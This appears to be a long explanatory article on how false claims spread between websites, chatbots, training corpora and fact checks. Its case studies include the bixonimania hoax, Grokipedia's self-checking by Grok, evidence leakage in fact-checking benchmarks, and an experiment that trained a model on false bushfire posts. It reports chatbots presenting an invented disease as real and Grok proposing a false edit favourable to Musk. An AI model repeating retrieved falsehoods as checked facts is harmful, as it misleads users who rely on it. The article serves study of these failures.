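| GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl | Comparison of models and their datasets | Inferred |
| Models put it into papers in the 2020s | Timing | Inferred from weak evidence |

Publishers gave the phrase some authority before they corrected it. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 after an investigation found several problems, including compromised peer review. Another publisher, MDPI, changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in one of its papers. But Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. The journal's editor explained it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected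 that bacterial cellulose isn't a vegetative structure, and Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

The Problematic Paper Screener checks 130 million articles a week for known signs of fabricated text, which now include the phrase. It can find other copies of this error, but somebody has to notice a new error before the software can look for it.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American that she had mentioned the name in several kinds of sources to make it seem credible (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

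Chris Stokel-Walker told the full story in a *Nature* feature in April 2026. Two summaries of it, Dnews's *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* and Fanpage.it's *Il caso della bixonimania, la malattia inesistente*, date the first blog posts to 15 March 2024. Both rely on *Nature*, so their agreement does not independently confirm the date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two posts on the blogging site Medium describe bixonimania |
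| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini present it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 27 April 2024 | The search engine Perplexity gives its prevalence as 1 in 90,000 |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* mentions the condition |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its feature |
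| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

Both preprints (scientific papers posted before peer review) have an invented lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name means roughly "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) states in its results section that the "entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals". Both thank a nonexistent university for funding, in particular its "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery".

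Specialists would have had other reasons for doubt. The preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, roughly the range from green to red. The second mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types have Roman numerals. The name was another clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

The hoax also contained circular reporting. The first preprint cites a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", but the reference leads to the Medium account where the team had put its blog posts. The entry is labeled as fictional, but software that only counts documents would still count the preprint and the blog as two sources.

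### Answers from search results

Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said it was caused by too much exposure to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some prompts named it, and others were questions about discolored eyelids and blue light.

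Several reports get the order of events wrong. For example, Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Gemini and ChatGPT began to treat the disease as real within weeks of the fake studies. But Copilot and Gemini gave their answers 13 days before the first preprint appeared. The reference to the Sideshow Bob Foundation and the statement that the paper was made up were not yet online, so those two chatbots could not have overlooked them. At that time they could have found little besides the Medium posts and any other mentions the team had planted.

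Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through training. She told Scientific American that language models are built on Common Crawl, so whatever goes into the archive comes out as information. She also mentioned that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. Four weeks is probably too short to crawl the posts, train a model on them and release it, whereas retrieval needs only a search engine that has indexed the posts.

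Perplexity's answer is even stronger evidence of retrieval. The prevalence of 1 in 90,000 appears in the abstract of the first preprint, which had gone online the day before. It may also have appeared earlier in one of the Medium posts, whose title was a question about how many people suffer from bixonimania. A figure this specific almost certainly came from one of the team's texts, and a model is very unlikely to have learned it in pretraining by then.

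The abstracts may also explain why the jokes made no difference, since neither mentions that the study is invented. Search systems often pass only short extracts to a model, so a chatbot could have answered from an abstract without receiving the sentence that reveals the hoax. This is a guess, because the reports do not include the text that the chatbots retrieved.

Not every answer proves that a chatbot had found the posts. A model can invent a plausible description of an unfamiliar disease when a user's question implies the disease is real. Copilot could have produced its quoted remark this way, since it contains nothing specific to the hoax. Gemini's mention of blue light is stronger evidence, unless the prompt had already mentioned it.

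Bixonimania was an extreme data void because nobody had used the name before. At first, the team had written every page about it, and none denied that it existed, so *t* was zero in the frequency formula q = f / (f + t). A handful of texts could therefore supply a model's whole answer.

Osmanovic Thunström says that when she asked about symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots could offer the invented diagnosis, but not that many patients would have received it.

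By 2025 the posts and preprints were old enough to have entered the training data of new models. Some later answers may have come from the models' weights rather than from search, but no one seems to have published a test of models on bixonimania with search turned off. Such a test would need a control, such as an equally plausible invented disease that has never appeared online, because a model might accept any name that a user presents as a diagnosis.

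### The paper in *Cureus*

In November 2024, the hoax appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 patients at an Indian hospital who had dark circles around their eyes, a condition called periorbital melanosis (POM). It found that patients with more severe cases spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, the paper states that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites a source for this.

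They added in the journal that further research on the mechanism was under way. This is slightly stronger than the claim in the preprints, which only call for such research.

It is unclear whether a chatbot was involved. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that academics increasingly rely on AI without reading their sources, and a chatbot could have supplied the sentence or the reference. But the authors could also have found a preprint through an ordinary literature search and read only the abstract. Unlike the chatbots in April 2024, they had access to the full texts, including the jokes.

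*Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann reports that the reason given in the retraction notice was three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The paper had been available for 16 months by then, so any crawl from that period could contain it without a warning.

According to Osmanovic Thunström, the journal paper made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. This would be a loop much like citogenesis, with a journal in place of a newspaper. That is plausible because a peer-reviewed paper may rank higher in a search than a blog post. But she doesn't describe comparing answers from before and after November 2024, and the companies changed their models and search systems in the meantime.

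### After the hoax became public

Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* three days after the feature in *Nature*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". A search for the disease now returns news articles about the hoax and a Wikipedia page. This should make it much easier for chatbots with web access to answer correctly, but there seems to be no systematic comparison of their answers before and after the coverage.

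The available examples mainly show that the answers were unstable. In March 2026, ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* was that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, its answer was that the disease was real. The feature came out shortly after the correct answer, so it can't have caused that answer. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's technology had become better at providing accurate medical information, but the second answer shows that the improvement was unreliable in this case.

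It would be useful to ask the same questions many times, with and without search. If an improvement persisted without search, that would suggest it came from the model's weights, either because a new model had trained on the coverage or because its developers had taught it to be more skeptical of unfamiliar diagnoses.

### Model-written text as training data

Researchers increasingly write papers with chatbots' help, and those papers can become training data for later models. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that the librarian Andrew Gray searched papers for words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "intricate" and "meticulous". He estimated that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023, slightly more than 1% of that year's total, may have involved a language model. The method can't distinguish a paper that a chatbot wrote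 from one whose author used a chatbot to polish a few sentences.

The share on the web is probably much higher. Pew Research Center's figure of 10% for all pages describes what a crawler would find in July 2026, including old pages. Its figure of 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is closer to the rate at which AI text is being added. Together, the figures would imply that about 29% of all the pages were newer than ChatGPT if the detector made no mistakes and the dated pages were typical, which is unlikely. Neither figure measures how much AI text remains in a training corpus after filtering.

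François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that errors like "vegetative electron microscopy" will cause more problems as training data includes more text written by language models. A more general worry, called model collapse, is that models will lose variety and quality if they train on the output of earlier models.

For a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations wrote worse and more repetitive text. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The decline was much milder when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round.

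One cause of collapse is that a finite sample leaves things out. If a phrase would appear *k* times on average in a dataset written by a model, the chance that it doesn't appear at all is about e⁻ᵏ, or 37% when *k* is 1. If the next model trains only on a dataset that lacks the phrase, it can't recover it, so rare material tends to disappear first.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, that new text on the web joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on children's stories and found that performance got worse from one generation to the next when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original stories. They also proved that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data is replaced, but never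 exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if data accumulates.

The reply assumes that each new model trains on everything collected so far. A developer with a fixed training budget might train on only a sample of the growing collection, and the original text would then make up a smaller part of each new sample.

### Variety and a single false claim

Accumulation can preserve a corpus's variety without making any particular claim in it less common. In the bridge example, forty of the fifty pages give the false year, 1931. Suppose a model matches these frequencies and writes fifty new pages, choosing the year at random according to its probabilities. The next model trains on those pages, and so on.

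The expected share of 1931 remains 0.8, but chance makes the actual share drift. One measure of variety is *D*, the probability that two randomly chosen pages give different years, which starts at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. When each generation of *N* pages replaces the last, the expected value after *k* generations is

Dₖ = D₀ (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

With fifty pages, half the variety disappears in about 34 generations. Eventually only one year remains, and there is an 80% chance it is the false one.

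If each batch of fifty pages joins the earlier ones instead, it has less and less influence on the total. The expected value of *D* is then

Dₖ = D₀ (1 − 1/(4N)) (1 − 1/(9N)) … (1 − 1/((k + 1)²N))

The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.645, so the loss never exceeds 0.645/N, or 1.3% for fifty pages. Almost all the variety remains, but the expected share of the false year is still 0.8.

The outcome is worse if the software always writes the most probable year, as chatbots set to avoid unlikely answers tend to do. After ten generations, the four combinations give these expected values:

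| New pages | How the model chooses a year | Share of 1931 | Chance that two pages disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old ones | At random, by probability | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Join old ones | At random, by probability | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Replace old ones | Always the most probable | 1.00 | 0 |
| Join old ones | Always the most probable | 0.98 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the corpus still contains the ten true pages, but 540 pages now give the false year, all derived from one report.

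This calculation leaves out filters, people who correct mistakes, and readers who stop linking to bad pages. It also assumes that models write about the bridge as often as people did. Still, it shows that keeping human text remedies lost variety but doesn't correct a false claim already in that text.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a rare phrase, so it would probably be among the first to disappear if each generation of synthetic text replaced everything before it. It survives because journals keep their old scans and published papers online. When new text is added to old text rather than replacing it, rare errors persist for the same reason that rare facts do. A developer could delete every page that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove the articles that explain why it is nonsense.

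## Fact checks that rest on the claim they check

Keeping human text in a corpus does not remove false claims from it, so someone has to find and correct them. But a person or chatbot checking a claim may find only repetitions of it. A fact check is circular if its evidence comes from the claim itself, or from a language model that trained on the claim or retrieved it. This resembles citogenesis, except that the result is a fact-check verdict instead of a citation.

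For example, a chatbot asked whether the bridge opened in 1931 may find three of the reworded pages and confirm the year. Its answer provides no new evidence, because all three pages derive from the same mistaken report.

### How much three reports are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should count. It starts from the odds of a claim, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiplies them by a factor for each report:

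Final odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each factor *r* is the chance that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would appear if the claim were false. Both chances are conditional on the reports already counted.

Suppose the prior odds that 1931 is right are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that an outlet doing its own research is three times as likely to report 1931 if that year is right as if it is wrong. Three independent reports give odds of 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or a probability of about 87%. But an outlet that copies an earlier report will publish 1931 whether or not it is right, so its factor is 1. If all three reports are copies of one text, the odds are 1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75, or about 43%, so 1931 is still more likely wrong than right.

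Readers often can't tell who copied. Suppose an outlet that does its own research reports 1931 with probability 0.6 if the year is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so its report multiplies the odds that 1931 is right by 3. The first outlet reports 1931, and two later outlets each have a 50% chance of copying it. Each later outlet then gives 1931 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the year is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is wrong. Its report multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33, so even a 50% risk of copying removes most of a report's value as evidence.

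| Evidence for 1931 | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| Three copies of one report | 0.75 | 43% |
| One report, plus two from outlets that copy half the time | 1.33 | 57% |
| Three independent reports | 6.75 | 87% |
| Three copies and a chatbot's confirmation, wrongly counted as four independent reports | 20.25 | 95% |

The last row shows the harm a circular check can do. The chatbot read the same three copies, so the probability should have stayed at 43%.

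Agreement between chatbots should similarly count as weaker evidence. Two models that trained on many of the same pages, or that use the same search engine, are likely to make the same mistake, so the second answer adds less support for the claim and its factor is closer to 1.

### One model as author and checker

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on October 27, 2025, as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model Grok writes the articles and chooses their citations. Each article carries the label "Fact-checked by Grok", according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times*, so the model that wrote the text is also its stated fact-checker.

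Readers can suggest changes through a form, but Grok accepts or rejects them. Grok also submits its own suggestions, which made up more than three-quarters of the total by early 2026, according to *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center in Columbia Journalism Review. Many of Grok's suggestions seemed to draw on trending topics or daily news on Musk's social network, X.

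Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it did not approve them automatically. But the rejection that the article describes was based on relevance, not truth. Grok considered the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's refusal of a television interview a minor personal conflict, and turned down its own proposal to mention it. On January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding that Musk had never been mentioned in the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, although the batch released the day before mentioned him several times. Columbia Journalism Review does not report whether Grok accepted this proposal.

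A model that rereads its own draft can catch mistakes, and a new search might find better evidence. But if the review uses the same weights and search results as the draft, the two can't count as independent sources.

Grokipedia later stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions in the three months before their August report. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. The SpaceX article did not mention the company's June 12 stock market listing, even though several readers had suggested adding it.

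A frozen encyclopedia is like an old Wikipedia dump that search engines can still find. If Grok copied an error from Wikipedia before the freeze, a later correction on Wikipedia would not have reached the copy. The edit log is also an unreliable record of where a statement came from. DiResta and Robertson found that an apparent mass rewrite on March 14 made many accepted suggestions appear as rejected, even where the articles still contained the changes.

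### Text and citations compared with Wikipedia's

Two encyclopedias that agree count as two sources only if neither copied the other. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the entire site, within three days of its launch and compared them with the English Wikipedia of the same week. They found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies, but he and Mantzarlis have published their data and code.

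To measure similarity, they cut the articles into passages of 250 tokens and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. Unrelated encyclopedia articles also have fairly similar embeddings, so these scores aren't percentages of identical wording. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, Law (2026) found an average of 0.79 for articles on the same topic and about 0.62 for mismatched pairs, although his scale may differ from theirs.

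Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both describe an Indian power station as "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's version has no notice crediting Wikipedia. Grokipedia's citations don't show the connection either, since only about 1 in 100,000 led to Wikipedia or a related site.

Estimates of how much Grok copied depend on the method. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of the Grokipedia entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and the rest were substantially rewritten. But even a rewritten article is not independent if Grok started from Wikipedia's text. The sites also attract partly different contributors, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which used data from shortly after Grokipedia began accepting suggestions, but this matters little for a sentence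 Grok copied before anyone suggested a change.

Grokipedia may also influence Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. In the study, biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart afterward received more human editing, and the increase was larger where the two versions differed more. These findings alone do not show that editors copied from Grokipedia, but a Wikipedia editor who used it as a source could complete a citogenesis loop between the two encyclopedias.

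Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited weaker sources than Wikipedia. Websites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Among articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited at least one site on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia should do well by its own editors' standards, but Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on ratings from outside experts. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) also concluded that Grokipedia took less care than Wikipedia with sourcing and accuracy.

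The studies seem to conflict over academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the citations in 1,000 pairs of articles in September 2026 and found that the share of citations to academic sources was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. The results differ partly because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified a scholarly book as academic even when the citation linked to Google Books or the Internet Archive. They also sampled articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised especially often, and such articles tend to get more attention than most.

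In the same comparison, Grokipedia's share of user-generated content was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. These categories describe the kinds of sources but not whether they are independent.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta gives an example from her own Grokipedia entry, which originally included the claim that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. She denies this and traces the claim to the commentator Mike Benz, from whom it spread to the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on Twitter's internal documents. By her account, Grok repeated a claim already in circulation, although she presents it as a hallucination. Anyone who used the entry to check the earlier reports would have found the same claim again, labeled as reliable.

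### GPT-5.2 cites Grokipedia

According to *The Indian Express*, *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The model cited it on subjects including Holocaust deniers and political structures in Iran. In one case the model repeated debunked claims about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in the trial involving David Irving.

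GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked it to repeat misinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or media bias against Donald Trump. It seems to have cited Grokipedia where there was little other coverage, as with the Pravda network. But the test was small, and the newspaper chose the questions. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, including on harmless subjects such as petroleum production and Scottish ales.

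OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's web search draws on a broad range of public sources, applies safety filters and shows users its citations. A citation lets a reader find the Grokipedia page, but Grokipedia rarely cites Wikipedia, even for text that came from there. The reader would have to compare the two articles to find the connection.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* warned of a recursive loop between language models, but acknowledged that citing AI-generated text differs from training on it. ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia show only that it retrieved the pages. The tests took place at most about three months after Grokipedia launched, so GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have learned those articles in pretraining.

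Larger counts give very different impressions of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that Ahrefs found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%, and English Wikipedia in about 2.9 million. Profound, another marketing company, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.01% to 0.02%. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk's Grokipedia* gives the same figures, but both stories rely on The Verge.

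One measure counts answers and the other counts citations, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If each ChatGPT answer had ten citations, and the 1.9% of answers with a Grokipedia link had one such link each, Grokipedia's share of citations would be about 0.19%, still roughly ten to twenty times Profound's figure. The companies probably used different prompts, and neither set necessarily resembles ordinary users' questions.

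In March 2026, Law reported 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. According to Peec, a company that analyzes visibility in AI search, Grokipedia's Google ranking had already fallen in late January and early February, along with its citations in ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported a further decline in April and added in August that the drops were continuing.

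This decline is some of the best evidence that the citations came from retrieval, because a change in Google's rankings does not alter a model's weights. OpenAI might also have started filtering the site after the January report, which could explain why citations fell in ChatGPT but not why they fell in Google's products. The drop in citations does not show whether newer models have trained on Grokipedia, and DiResta still posed this as a question in a conversation published by Lawfare in August 2026.

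### Grok's replies and Community Notes

Users of X can ask Grok to comment on a post, and it replies publicly. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that people used it mainly to get information and verify claims. X also has Community Notes, where registered contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading or lacking context. The two systems mostly covered different posts.

*Fact-check?* (2026) compared them on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Contributors had written no note for 84.4% of these posts. Only 968 posts, or 3.3%, displayed a note when the researchers collected their data, while Grok had given 30,390 answers. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 55 posts displayed one before that question.

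Within a minute, Grok can find and compare published sources, but it cannot phone a witness or wait for an archive to open. That is enough for an old claim with good coverage. For a new claim, the available pages may be mostly the original post and repetitions of it, so Grok would have little beyond the claim itself on which to base its first answer. It also can't use a note that appears hours after that answer.

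The difference matters most when a post is supposedly true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes verifying posts in this sample, but X never displays such notes. Users can therefore see a claim confirmed by Grok but not by Community Notes, and copied reports are more likely to inflate confirmations than any other verdict.

These figures from *Fact-check?* measure coverage and speed, not how often Grok was right. The sites Grok cites don't establish its accuracy either. Law (2026), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)*, ranked Reddit first among the sites that Grok cited in answers to a broad set of US queries. A Reddit thread may contain a firsthand report or a copied rumor, and readers can't tell which from the domain name.

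Models can also draft Community Notes for people to rate. If a model summarizes three pages copied from the same source, and raters approve the note because it has three links, their approval adds no evidence for the claim. Raters would need to notice that the pages share a source, or bring evidence of their own.

Notes written by people are not always independent of other checks either. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes on posts connected to broader narratives or conspiracy theories were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. If Grok then cited such a note to confirm its verdict, a reader might count the fact-check, the note and Grok's verdict as three separate checks, when there was only one.

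### When the evidence contains the verdict

Research on automated fact-checking has a related problem. Researchers typically take claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged, let a system search the web for evidence, and compare its verdict with the published one. But the search may return the published fact check itself, so the system can score well by reading the verdict there. This is called evidence leakage.

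Glockner and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argued that realistic tests must exclude such evidence. To find it automatically, they compared the address of each retrieved snippet with a list of fact-checking sites and searched its title and text for telltale wording. This method also caught some snippets that did not contain a verdict on the claim being checked. For example, it flagged opinion pieces that complained about fake news, and it treated a page about HIV-infected oranges from Libya as leaked evidence for a claim about HIV-infected chocolate eggs.

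*Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) argues that removing the original fact check isn't enough to hide the verdict. Another organization may have checked the same claim, or a newspaper may have reported the verdict. A blocklist of fact-checking sites would miss the newspaper report, just as deduplication misses a reworded copy. The paper also cites evidence that the articles fact-checkers rely on can indirectly reveal the verdict.

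Leakage could inflate test scores. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time when it finds a published verdict and 60% of the time otherwise. If 70% of the test claims have leaked verdicts, the system scores 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%, but its accuracy on new claims that nobody has checked would be 60%.

Finding a reliable published check is useful to a user, but it is a mistake to treat the system's verdict as a second, independent check or as evidence of how the system would handle an unchecked claim. Similarly, if researchers test Grok on old claims, it may find verdicts that did not exist when users first asked. A more realistic test would record Grok's answers as new claims appear and compare them with professional checks published later.

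### From one claim to a later model

In a complete loop, a model repeats a false claim, someone publishes its answer as a fact check, a crawler archives the fact check, and a later model trains on it and confirms the claim. The evidence differs greatly from step to step.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim enters a model's answer | GPT-5.2 on Richard Evans, Copilot and Gemini on bixonimania | Observed, most likely through retrieval |
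| The answer becomes a published check | Grok's public replies on X, Grokipedia's "Fact-checked by Grok" label | Models publish checks, but how many are circular is unknown |
| A crawler archives the check | Triedman and Mantzarlis collected almost all of Grokipedia | Possible, but not traced into a training corpus |
| A later model trains on the check | Llama 3.1 completed an RT article and a CGTN press release | Shown for other texts |
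| That model confirms the claim because of the check | None in these studies | Untested |

None of these studies followed one claim through all the links, and evidence for each link separately does not show that the loop is common. If four links each held for one claim in ten, independently of one another, only one claim in 10,000 would pass through all four. That might still be many claims across the web, but nobody can estimate the number from isolated examples.

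Grokipedia's history offers a way to test part of the loop. Triedman and Mantzarlis released a public copy of the launch version. The text apparently changed in the rewrite of March 14, then seems to have stayed fixed from late April until at least August 2026. Researchers could look for false statements that first appeared in one of these versions and test whether later models complete them, using the control that Cooper and colleagues recommend. However, a model that completes a statement might have learned it from Triedman and Mantzarlis's copy, and the test would not show whether the articles had changed the model's answers.

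### What a professional check can add

Professional fact-checkers can break a circle by bringing in evidence that does not derive from the claim. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes them as gathering evidence for and against a claim and publishing it with their verdict. The 13,106 PolitiFact checks in its dataset contain 49,718 links to evidence, an average of 3.8 per check. Several links could lead to copies of one report, but readers can follow them to check whether the sources are independent.

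Counting copies as independent reports also weakens a good correction. Suppose a fact-checker finds minutes of a council meeting about the bridge's opening in 1913, and such a document is 20 times as likely to exist if 1931 is wrong as if it is right. For a reader who correctly counts the three copies as one report, the odds for 1931 fall from 0.75 to 0.0375, a probability of 3.6%. A reader who counts them as three independent reports starts from odds of 6.75 and still gives 1931 a probability of 25% after seeing the minutes.

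A fact-checker can help even without finding the minutes. Showing that all three reports came from one text would bring the confidence of a reader who had counted them as independent back from 87% to 43%. Watch enthusiasts and the writer Ben Koo did similar work when they traced errors to Wikipedia.

Professional fact-checking takes time, so a chatbot will often answer before a check exists. Once published, the check can give later searches something better to retrieve. But it has to repeat the false claim to refute it, and a crawler collects both the claim and the refutation.

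## Training on a false story and on its correction

Researchers can compare what a model learns from a false report and from a corrected one by training otherwise identical models on each. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had made more than 180 arrests for arson. In a second set of experiments, they tested whether a model that answers a factual question correctly also uses the correct fact when making a decision.

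### How 183 legal actions became 183 arsonists

The number came from a police statement of 6 January 2020. Tian and Rizoiu could no longer open the original page, but copies survive, such as The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020). Since 8 November, police had taken legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people over bushfire offences. Only 24 of them faced charges for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match.

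The next day, News Corp reported 183 arrests under the headline "Arson arrest toll soars", according to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021). Donald Trump Jr. then tweeted about more than 180 "alleged arsonists". One of the Facebook posts in the experiment claimed that "183 arsonists were arrested in one province". The figure of 183 was real, but it was not a count of arrested arsonists.

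The corrections draw on the same police statement. CNN (2020) distinguished cautions from charges. Snopes' *Were 'Nearly 200' People Arrested for Deliberately Starting Australia Bushfires?* (2020) gave the correct figure of 24 but wrote that all 183 people had been charged, so a model trained on this correction could learn a smaller error.

### False posts, corrected posts and neutral text

Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining a small Qwen model, identified as Qwen3.5 in the main text but as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters in the appendices. They trained each copy on 256,000 tokens. One group of copies received 100 passages from the false posts, a second received corrected versions in the same positions, and a third received neutral text there. The false passages made up 1.76% of the tokens and apparently repeated two excerpts, much as a corpus might contain many copies of one post.

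All three groups also trained on accurate passages about other police action, including the 183 people, so a model that mentioned 183 may not have learned the number from the false posts.

Each group had three training runs with different random seeds. The researchers gave every model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. None contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Two annotators who did not know which text a model had trained on labeled the answers:

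| Training text | Asserted arson arrests | Gave a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Training on the false posts affected briefings the most. Seven of nine asserted that people had been arrested for arson, and none of the briefings in the other two groups did.

Models trained on the corrected posts mostly did not repeat the false story, but they did not learn the right number either. One wrote that police had charged 14 people over deliberately lit fires. The figure for neutral text is low probably because those models mentioned charges less often, not because they were well informed. One of them wrote that bushfire activity was "at a low level".

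The results also varied between runs. Of the 12 answers from each of the three models trained on the false posts, two, five and eight asserted that there had been arrests. No model in the other groups gave more than one such answer. With only three matched pairs of runs, the models trained on the false posts would have the higher count in every pair one time in eight even if the posts had no effect, so the evidence rests mainly on the size of the gap.

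"Corrected" here means that the model was trained on corrected posts instead of the false ones. The comparison measures the benefit of replacing false text before training. It doesn't test whether a correction repairs a model that has already learned the false version, or how a model responds when its corpus contains both.

### The number and the wording

Only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. An audit that searched only for 183 would have missed eight of the 15.

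To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. They again trained three models on each version and gave them four new prompts:

| Number in the text | Wording in the text | Asserted arson arrests | Gave 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
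| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

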